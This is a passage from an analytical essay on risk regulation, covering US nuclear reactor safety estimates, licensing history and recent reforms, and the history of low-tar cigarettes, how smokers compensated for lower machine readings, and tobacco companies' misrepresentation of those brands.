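The probabilities in the middle column come from fault trees, which Bell Labs developed for the US missile programme in 1962. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as emergency cooling failing to start, and works backwards to every combination of stuck valves, broken pumps and lost power that could cause it. Analysts then estimate how many people each radioactive release would harm, multiply that number by the release's probability, and add up the results.

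Like Fouchier's estimate for bird flu research, this multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a power failure knocked out both the emergency cooling and the containment's defences in one of every 200 pipe breaks, the chance of a release would be at least one in 200,000, five times the figure in the table. Nuclear engineers already knew the danger of such shared failures, because a common defect had disabled the relays meant to shut down a West German reactor.

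The study estimated that with 100 plants in operation, a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident would be one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a road accident. According to its most famous comparison, other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

That comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Introductory Note*, a critical account, lists the study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. By these figures, the headline comparison left out 93% of the deaths in the worst accident. A footnote in the summary explained that no comparable long-term figures existed for other kinds of disaster. The summary also left the judgment of whether the risk was acceptable to a broader part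 of society.

The publicity was less careful. When the final report appeared in October 1975, Congress had already abolished the AEC and created the NRC, whose only mission was safety. But the NRC said in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), later quoted the release in a statement he sent to Congress.

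Hendrie's statement also records that the AEC had started the study to prepare its advice on extending the Price–Anderson Act, so the agency evidently wanted the estimate for a decision about the industry's future as well as for engineering. Congress renewed the Act two months after the final report came out, though the timing doesn't prove that the study persuaded anyone.

### The NRC withdraws its support

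Congressman Morris Udall doubted the study, and especially its summary, so in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because data were scarce and partly because nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause. It also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, rather than a summary of the report.

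On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, but it did not reject the whole study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study's figures, argued that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and were more likely too pessimistic. Even an error of that size would matter little against a 10,000-fold advantage, but Lewis's group had concluded that nobody could put such tight limits on the error.

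Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Wellock credits the study with identifying important weaknesses that led to the accident. Lewis, interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, had recommended using the method to direct regulators' attention to the weakest parts of a plant. A risk assessment must estimate the total risk correctly to reassure the public, but it can guide regulators even if that estimate is badly wrong, because for that purpose it only has to rank the dangers roughly in the right order.

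### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. In August 1986, the NRC settled on two goals. People living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. To make the first goal measurable, the NRC said a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death or of death from cancer.

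| Type of death | People considered | Existing yearly risk | Most that the plant should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident | Average person within 1 mile | About 1 in 1,600, from all accidents | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| Cancer death from the plant's operation | Population within 10 miles | About 1 in 500, from all cancers | About 1 in 500,000 |

The accident rate in the table comes from the Reactor Safety Study, which used data from 1969. The cancer rate is roughly that of the mid-1980s. If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles of a plant exactly at the cancer limit, the plant would be expected to cause one cancer death every five years, or eight over a 40-year licence. About 8,000 of those people would die of cancers with other causes over the same period, so nobody could detect the extra deaths in health records.

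The goals limit the risk to each person, whatever the number of people exposed. The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out that the cancer goal was for this reason not a measure of risk to society. The goals also take no account of the number of plants. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a supporting benchmark, that the chance of severe core damage should be less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 100 reactors only just met it, the chance of at least one such accident in 30 years would be

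1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 26%.

With 1,000 reactors, the chance of at least one accident would be 95%, even if every plant met the benchmark. Most of these accidents would kill nobody if the containment held. But the NRC set no goal for contaminated land or lost property, so an accident that forced thousands of people from their homes could count for very little under its goals.

The safety goals probably did not cause much new building, because they were not licensing requirements and utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1986. They mattered more to existing plants. Before the NRC could require an improvement beyond adequate protection, it normally compared the expected gain in safety with thresholds based on the goals, and then considered the cost. By defining "safe enough", the NRC also gave plant owners an argument against further requirements.

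That argument is reasonable if the plants are that safe. In 1990 the NRC said the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the goals. *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a later NRC study in which the cancer risk was thousands of times below the goal. That result covers only selected accident scenarios at the plants studied, and it depends on the same kind of calculation that Lewis's group criticized.

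### The comparison with coal

Defenders of nuclear power can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the licensing regime saved lives, because the main alternative was coal. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large plant can generate in a year. The committee proposed rejecting any nuclear plant expected to cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and aiming for fewer than two, well below the lowest estimate for coal.

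American reactors now generate roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the committee's rates, producing that electricity from coal would kill between 800 and 16,000 people annually. The worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study would kill about 48,000, including cancer deaths. The ordinary operation of coal plants would therefore kill as many people as that accident every 3 to 60 years. The upper estimate for coal is too high for a modern plant with good pollution controls, but estimates of actual deaths, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, are still far lower for nuclear power than for coal.

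The argument depends on what the reactors replaced. In the 1960s and 1970s, the usual alternative for a large American power station was coal. Nuclear power saved fewer lives if utilities would otherwise have burned natural gas, or if customers would have used less electricity. The AEC withheld an alarming estimate and the NRC publicized a misleading one, but the plants they licensed probably did much less harm than the coal plants utilities would have built instead. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that kept a utility burning coal could cause more deaths than it prevented.

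## How nuclear regulation came to constrain new plants

American utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973, but after 1978 they ordered none for almost 30 years. During the 1970s, courts, citizen groups and a new regulator gained ways to delay a plant or force changes to it. Safety rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, but they do not fully explain the collapse in orders, because utilities had nearly stopped ordering before the strictest rules arrived.

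### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. A reactor's effects include the warm water it releases as well as its radiation. The AEC told its licensing boards to ignore effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them at a hearing, and it accepted other agencies' word that a plant met water-quality standards.

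Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and won in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, 1971). The judges wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and deal only with disputes that others brought to it, and they called its reliance on other agencies a "total abdication of responsibility". *Resources* reported that year that the AEC now had to examine a broad range of environmental effects for every plant that sought a construction permit or an operating licence.

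The ruling gave opponents a much easier case to win. Proving a reactor unsafe meant arguing with the AEC's engineers about probabilities, but a judge could tell from the statute and the file whether the AEC had skipped part of its environmental analysis.

Licensing slowed while AEC staff wrote the new analyses, but utilities' reactor orders rose from 21 in 1971 to 38 in 1972 and 42 in 1973. The Calvert Cliffs plant itself began operating in 1975.

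### The emergency cooling hearings

In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam blew much of the emergency cooling water away before it could reach a simulated reactor core. The AEC was by then relying on emergency cooling to prevent meltdowns. It issued interim standards and called a national hearing on them, hoping to settle the question once so that opponents could not reopen it at every plant.

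The sessions ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. Citizen groups, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, used them to cross-examine the AEC's experts. Several researchers from the agency's laboratories admitted under questioning that they doubted the calculations behind the standards. The critics had no reactor laboratory of their own, but the right to question witnesses let them draw on the expertise of the AEC's researchers.

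In December 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed in an accident for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It also required utilities to use more pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. Some plants had to run below full power for a time. Licensing continued, although the critics had wanted it to stop. The hearing made the rules stricter, but it also gave the industry a settled standard to build to, and a utility that met it could once again expect a licence.

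### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress ended the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator in 1974. President Ford signed the law in October, and two new agencies began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, and the other agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

The NRC's commissioners, unlike the AEC's, were not responsible for promoting nuclear power, so they could refuse or delay a plant without neglecting part of their job. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and took their rules with them. Supporters of nuclear power also had reason to welcome the split, since people might trust a regulator more if it wasn't promoting reactors.

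### New rules after Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and additional instruments. It also required more documentation that builders had followed the safety rules, and stationed its own inspectors at construction sites.

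From 1980 a plant also needed an emergency plan for people living within about 10 miles, which in practice required local governments to cooperate. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that residents near the nearly finished Shoreham plant on Long Island could not evacuate safely, and it refused to take part in a plan. The NRC later changed its rules so that a utility could submit its own plan, and it licensed Shoreham in 1989. By then the owner had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service.

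Opponents had so much leverage because they could still object after a utility had spent the money to build a reactor. The utility needed a permit to build it and a separate licence to run it. If a utility had borrowed $2 billion at 12%, each year of delay cost it $240 million in interest alone. An objection could therefore be very expensive for the utility even if the NRC eventually rejected it.

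### Orders fell first

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, has counted orders and cancellations by year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
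| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Utilities ordered 70 reactors in 1973 and 1974 but only 13 in the next four years, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They finished none of the 41 they ordered after 1973. The accident and the rules that followed may explain some of the later cancellations and why orders did not recover, but they do not explain the earlier collapse in orders.

Weak demand explains much of the cancellation of nuclear plants. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but growth fell to around 3% after the oil embargo of 1973. A utility that planned for 7% growth and got 3% would have overestimated demand by 46% after ten years. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in these years, which nuclear rules can't explain.

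Borrowing also became much more expensive. The prime rate, which American banks charge their best customers, reached 21.5% in December 1980. High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than most power stations, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. They also made regulatory delay more expensive, so the costs of regulation can't be neatly separated from the costs of high interest rates.

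### What made the plants expensive

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the best attempt to break down the cost increase. It begins with the "overnight" cost of 107 American plants, meaning what each would have cost without interest during construction. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per unit of capacity rose to about 2.15 times its previous level. Costs rose even among plants built to the same standard design. This was true of all four designs examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

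For one Westinghouse design, 72% of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a 1988 government account, the causes were the growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and the resulting low morale. In the worst cases, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, builders had to redo large parts of half-finished plants. Equally strict but stable rules would presumably have cost much less. But some of the changes followed real failures, such as a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and a regulator could hardly have waited for every plant under construction to open before acting on them.

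Workers also installed less steel and concrete per hour. This rate fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980 that points to the response to Three Mile Island. Yet according to interviews, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, largely because of crowded work areas, clashing schedules, and missing tools and materials, which are mostly management failures.

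Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, another 30% to redesign and other research and development, and most of the rest to worsening performance on site. They assigned these causes partly by judgment. Direct spending on the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

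The 30% figure is probably too low for the whole effect of safety regulation, because some of the redesign was for safety and crews may have worked badly because the rules kept changing. But even with a generous allowance for these effects, the companies that ran the projects would still be responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

### Building quickly in France and South Korea

France's state-owned utility, EDF, connected about 40 reactors to the grid during the 1980s. It ordered them in series of nearly identical plants, so the safety authority could review much of a design once and reuse the result. Local opponents protested, sometimes violently, but had far fewer opportunities than Americans to stop a plant in hearings or court. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

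South Korea took its early reactors and much of its safety regulation from abroad, especially the United States. Since 1990 it has built reactors faster than the global median. In 2019 the NRC certified a Korean design, the APR1400, so designs that would fail an American review can't explain the country's speed.

These comparisons suggest that plants can be built quickly under strict technical standards if the standards don't change and one organization builds the same design repeatedly. They don't show that weak outside scrutiny is harmless. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. France has also lost its advantage. EDF began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, after a long break from construction, and took 17 years to connect it to the grid.

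The cost figures are disputed too. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs exclude interest, which is a large share of the cost when a project runs late, and that nobody independent had verified the Korean figures. Both objections are fair, but including interest would widen the cost gap between slow American projects and fast ones. The doubts about the Korean data are more damaging, because South Korea is the clearest example of falling costs.

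### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. According to the order, utilities completed 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

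This comparison is unfair to the NRC because the agency could not license reactors that nobody applied to build. When applications resumed in the late 2000s, it approved more than a dozen reactors. Utilities completed two in Georgia for more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and abandoned two in South Carolina after spending $9 billion. The companies chose not to build the others. The order's argument about delay is stronger. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so when a review is slow, they pay more and wait longer.

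The order restores part of the AEC's double role. Under it, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had already told the NRC, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear power. The order also requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, set stringent conditions for when it can demand design changes during construction, and streamline public hearings.

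### Rethinking radiation doses

The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. The model predicts the same number of cancers whether 100 people receive one rem each or 10,000 people receive a hundredth of a rem each. If doses below some threshold did no harm, the second group would have no extra cancers, and money spent protecting them would be wasted.

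The ALARA principle, that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, rests largely on the no-threshold model. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC was proposing to drop ALARA but keep its dose limits. Facilities would have to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limits. The Department of Energy had already stopped using the principle.

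The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering standards. But the limits allow 5 rem a year, far above the average of around 0.1 rem among American nuclear workers who receive a measurable dose. The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's own habits to keep exposures down. If they do, the change will save less money than its supporters hope, since plants that saved a lot by dropping precautions would probably expose workers to higher doses.

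### Where the reforms stand

The NRC was supposed to finish its new rules by 23 November 2026 but missed the deadline. Nieh said in September that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In July, the NRC proposed the largest piece, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule either.

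The NRC has moved faster on rules about who reviews a reactor and for how long. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order lets companies support an application with data from reactors that the military or the Department of Energy has tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later the NRC announced final rules for opponents' hearings, which had often taken years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, and that most should finish in about a year.

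In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety committee. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying this would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". That spring, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had listed the planned rule under a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

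Environmental review may also give opponents less leverage than it once did. The NRC has proposed narrowing the scope of these reviews. In July 2026 a federal appeals court let the agency rely on one generic analysis of severe accidents when renewing plants' licences (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Using the same analysis for many plants avoids much repetition but leaves less room to argue about any particular plant.

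Demand has changed as much as the rules. AI data centres are a major reason electricity use is expected to rise, along with electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining, and the order names AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply. Some of this demand came before the reforms. In September 2024, eight months before the order, Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, which was undamaged when the one next to it melted. If utilities start ordering many reactors again, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth is due to lighter regulation, just as it is hard to tell how much of the collapse in the 1970s was due to stricter regulation.

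Except for ALARA, reformers have so far changed the basic safety standards less than the opportunities to invoke them. The NRC says its new hearing rules do not change the requirements for a licence. The legal test was "adequate protection" of the public both when the AEC licensed dozens of plants and when Suffolk County kept Shoreham shut. The county could demand an answer about evacuation after the owner had spent billions, whereas people living near the reactors of the 1960s had few ways to demand one.

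## Reduced-harm claims and low-tar cigarettes

Researchers could count the deaths from cigarettes, whereas nuclear regulators had to estimate the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer, and in 1953 scientists produced cancers in mice by painting their backs with tobacco tar, the residue left by the particles in smoke.

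Cigarette companies responded with filters, and later with "light" brands that gave off less tar in an official test. Health authorities at first encouraged the change. By 2009 light brands made up 84% of the American market (Roan, 2009, *Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit*), but people who smoked them took in about as much tar as before.

### Filters and light brands

Many smokers quit when they heard about the cancer findings, but most were addicted and couldn't or wouldn't. Health authorities reasoned that if tar caused cancer, cigarettes that delivered less tar should cause less cancer, and they endorsed low-tar brands during the 1960s. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, later concluded that the policy had failed but still described this reasoning as valid. The authorities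 had wrongly assumed that smokers would take in less tar from these brands.

Meanwhile, the companies denied that cigarettes caused any disease. Their internal documents describe filters that could remove particular poisons, and catalysts such as palladium that reduced cancer-causing chemicals in smoke. None of this work produced a cigarette scientifically shown to be less harmful. The National Cancer Institute points out that a company could not advertise such a cigarette as safer without admitting that its other brands were dangerous. Calling cigarettes "light" let companies suggest a health benefit without that admission.

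### The machine test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, adopted a standard test for tar in 1966. A machine took a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until it had smoked the cigarette down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, before cigarettes had filters. Companies agreed to publish the results in their advertisements. By convention, a "regular" cigarette gave more than 15 milligrams of tar, a "light" one about 6 to 15, and an "ultra-light" one less than about 6.

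Average tar readings fell from about 37 milligrams in 1954 to 12 in 1998, according to the National Cancer Institute's questions and answers about *Monograph 13*. Manufacturers could lower the readings in several ways. They could make the tobacco burn faster, so that the testing machine took fewer puffs. They could also lengthen the paper band around the filter, which made the machine stop sooner, although a person could still smoke the tobacco under the band.

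The most important change was a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Manufacturers did not have to alter the tobacco. In one comparison of Canadian brands, the tobacco in Players Extra Light contained the most nicotine and the tobacco in Players Full Flavour the least.

### How smokers made up the difference

Smokers addicted to nicotine adjust how they smoke to keep their intake steady. They may take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, or smoke more cigarettes. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, restoring the nicotine also restores the tar. Smokers could make these adjustments without any thought of risk, unlike drivers who might speed because they feel safer. Across 32 studies, people smoked considerably harder than the testing machine, taking an average puff of 43 millilitres every 34 seconds.

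Suppose, with invented numbers, that each millilitre of undiluted smoke contains 0.04 milligrams of tar. A light brand uses the same tobacco as a regular one, but holes in its filter let in air, which makes up 40% of each puff. The smoker in the table's last row used to smoke regular cigarettes exactly as the machine does.

| | Puffs | Size of puff | Undiluted smoke per puff | Total tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
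| Machine, regular brand | 10 | 35 ml | 35 ml | 14 mg |
| Machine, light brand | 10 | 35 ml | 21 ml | 8.4 mg |
| Smoker, light brand | 11 | 50 ml | 30 ml | 13.2 mg |

The machine reading drops by 40%, but the smoker's dose drops by only 6%. If harm is proportional to tar, total harm rises once people smoke about 6% more cigarettes. Anyone who relied on the machine reading would put that threshold at 67%.

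Smokers can make up for moderate dilution just by taking larger puffs. If a share d of each puff is air, the puff must be 1/(1 − d) times as large to deliver the same amount of smoke. For Marlboro Lights, with 23% air, the puff must grow from 35 to 45 millilitres, which is easy. For Carlton, an ultra-light brand with 83% air, it would have to grow to an impractical 206 millilitres.

Smokers of the most diluted brands could cover the holes instead. The holes were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, within easy reach of lips and fingers, and most smokers didn't know they were there. When researchers taped over all the holes on one ultra-light brand, the machine's tar reading nearly tripled, from 4.4 to 12.6 milligrams.

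Nobody is sure how common it was for smokers to cover the filter holes. Tar stains on discarded filters showed signs of blocking on 53% of light cigarettes in one study and 58% of ultra-lights in another. Industry scientists who looked for traces of saliva on British filters found that only 15% of smokers had covered any holes, but their method could not detect holes covered by fingers. Blocking also seems to have mattered little for Marlboro Lights, the most popular light brand. In an experiment, it made no difference to the amount of carbon monoxide smokers took in. Ordinary smokers of light cigarettes probably compensated mostly by taking larger and more frequent puffs.

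The most convincing evidence comes from blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Studies of ordinary smokers found little or no relationship between their cotinine levels and the nicotine reading of their brand. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands by choice appeared to compensate completely. Cotinine doesn't measure tar directly, so the conclusion about tar depends on the ratio of tar to nicotine staying about the same.

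### Fifty years without a measurable benefit

In 1999 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, asked for a review of how machine readings related to disease. More than ten outside experts wrote the review, Monograph 13, drawing on studies of cigarette design, smokers' behaviour, smoke chemistry, disease and marketing. They also did new analyses of American Cancer Society and California survey data, and had access to about 33 million pages of tobacco company files that lawsuits had made public.

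*Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*, a 2001 National Cancer Institute monograph, found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Two large American Cancer Society studies, begun more than 20 years apart, were especially persuasive. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with far lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer than those in the first, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long people had smoked. Some changes in tobacco growing, curing and manufacturing may have made matters worse, because they increased certain cancer-causing chemicals in the smoke.

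Earlier studies had repeatedly found lower lung cancer risks among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. In France, for example, *Changes in patterns of cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk* (Benhamou, Benhamou and colleagues, 1989) compared 1,057 men who had lung cancer with 1,503 who did not. Men who had switched to filters had a somewhat lower risk, but the difference was not statistically significant.

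Monograph 13 offers two explanations for such results. People who chose low-tar brands tended to worry more about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. If researchers recorded smoking habits only at the start of a study, they would have credited the brand with the benefits of quitting.

The other explanation is that many studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, but some smokers increased their number when they switched. Someone who went from 20 regular cigarettes to 25 light ones would be compared with people who smoked 25 regular ones. The switcher could look healthier than that group without having gained anything by switching.

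These explanations are plausible, but the monograph presented them only as possibilities. It put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a benefit, because a mistaken claim might discourage people from quitting. It therefore concluded that nobody had shown a benefit, which is a weaker claim than that there was none. It acknowledged that the risks for people who had smoked only low-tar brands were not yet fully known.

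### Did light cigarettes keep people smoking?

In a 1987 national survey, 44% of current smokers said they had at some time switched to a low-tar brand to reduce their health risk. Low-tar cigarettes harmed any of them who would otherwise have quit, even if each cigarette was no worse than a regular one.

*Cessation among smokers of "light" cigarettes* (Tindle, Rigotti and colleagues, 2006) used a national survey from 2000 to examine whether people who smoked light cigarettes for their health were less likely to quit. Of 12,285 current and former smokers, 37% had used light cigarettes to reduce health risks. Of these people, 37% had quit smoking, compared with 53% of those who had never used lights. CBS News reported that smokers of lights were "more than 50 percent less likely to quit", but the raw figures show that they were about 30% less likely to have quit. The larger number probably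 describes odds, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is this common.

If light cigarettes caused the whole gap, about 13% more people were smoking than would have been without them. That would make light cigarettes an enabling regime, despite the long decline in American smoking since the 1960s. The increase would also outweigh a small reduction in the harm from each cigarette. The estimate leaves out anyone who took up smoking because light brands seemed safer.

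But light cigarettes may not have caused the gap. Roan notes that the people who switched could be those who find quitting hardest. Timing may also matter, because somebody who quit in 1965 had little chance to try a light brand, while somebody who smoked until 2000 had decades. Long-term smokers would therefore be more likely to have used lights even if the lights had no effect.

A later analysis, *Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement* (Tindle, Shiffman and colleagues, 2009), avoided the timing problem by including only people who were smoking in 2002 and asking whether they had quit by 2003. It found that people who had ever switched to a lighter brand had 51% higher odds of trying to quit but 57% lower odds of succeeding. The results varied with their reasons for switching.

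| Reason for switching | Odds of quitting, compared with people who never switched |
|---|---|
| To quit smoking | 71% lower |
| Flavour | 54% lower |
| To reduce harm | No significant difference |

These results fit poorly with the theory that false reassurance kept people smoking, because those who switched to reduce harm should have been the most reassured. The low success rate among people who switched as a step towards quitting fits Roan's explanation better, because they may already have been struggling to stop. But only 8% of switchers gave harm reduction as their sole reason, so the estimate for that group may be imprecise. In contrast to these results, a 2003 study that Tindle and colleagues cite found that switching to lower-tar cigarettes made no difference to later quitting.

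Light cigarettes probably kept some people smoking, but these surveys can't show how many. Only an experiment that randomly assigned smokers to keep or change their brand could separate the effect of the cigarettes from differences between the smokers who chose them and those who didn't.

### What the companies knew

The evidence about the companies' intentions is much stronger. Philip Morris recognized in a 1961 memo that smokers would try to preserve their nicotine intake. In 1975 the company tested Marlboro Lights on people who usually smoked regular Marlboros, and a memo reported that these smokers "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake".

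Staff at British American Tobacco discussed the ethics openly. Governments published league tables that ranked brands by tar. In a 1977 document, staff asked whether the company should "cheat" smokers by designing cigarettes that ranked well in the tables but delivered more to people. In a 1984 document, staff recommended designs that would let smokers get a much larger dose, "irrespective of the ethics involved".

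The companies could reply that regulators also knew about compensation. In 1974 a Philip Morris employee argued that the company had no moral duty to tell the FTC that some people got more tar than the official figure. The government already urged smokers to take fewer puffs, so it evidently knew that intake varied, and scientists had published papers on the subject. Health officials bear some blame for continuing to recommend low-tar cigarettes, but the companies were selling to ordinary smokers, who did not read the scientific papers.

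In 2006, after a nine-month trial in a US government lawsuit, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had broken the federal racketeering law. According to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, she found that the companies had known for decades that filtered and low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce risk, and had misrepresented them to discourage smokers from quitting. The brief presents the government's side, but an appeals court unanimously upheld the main findings in 2009, and the companies' lawyer told that court they were not disputing any of the facts.

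The companies disputed the law instead. R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that "light" and "low-tar" accurately summarized the results of the official test. They did, which shows how useful a government measurement can be to an industry after it stops tracking the hazard. The appeals court had already rejected the claim that the FTC had approved the labels. It added that Kessler had not based her decision on those words alone, since the companies had run sophisticated campaigns to portray light brands as less harmful while knowing that they weren't. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

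Kessler's findings establish what the companies wanted light cigarettes to do but can't show how well the plan worked, so the disagreement among the studies of quitting still matters.

### The population test

A month after the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which put tobacco products under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Act bans labels such as "light", "mild" and "low" unless the FDA approves a claim of lower risk. To win approval for a claim of lower disease risk, a company must prove that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to individual users and benefits the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco.

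According to the National Law Review, the FDA considers how many people who would otherwise keep using a more harmful product are likely to switch, and how many non-users are likely to start. It also compares the product with approved treatments for quitting.

Whether a reduced-risk product does more good than harm depends heavily on how dangerous it is. If it carries 10% of the risk of cigarettes, each smoker who switches avoids 90 of every 100 units of harm and each new user adds 10, so the benefit disappears only when nine non-users start for every smoker who switches. If it carries 90% of the risk, one new user cancels the benefit from nine smokers who switch. If light cigarettes were as harmful as regular ones, switching had no benefit, and every new smoker or abandoned attempt to quit added to the total harm.

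The tobacco companies soon also argued that the Act made future violations unlikely, so the courts no longer needed to restrain them. The appeals court rejected this argument as well, according to the Department of Justice.

Banning the words did not immediately change how smokers thought about their brands. Manufacturers renamed many light cigarettes after colours. In *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* (2018), 43% of people surveyed by telephone said they had changed brands or styles to reduce their health risk, though some had presumably done so before the ban. Researchers could still identify a group who smoked "light" cigarettes.

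### Nicotine without smoke

Supporters of harm reduction argue that the failure of light cigarettes shouldn't discredit every substitute. Light cigarettes failed because smokers who made up for the reduced nicotine also took in more tar. A product that doesn't burn tobacco delivers nicotine without tar. Someone who uses more nicotine pouches than expected takes in more nicotine but still inhales no smoke.

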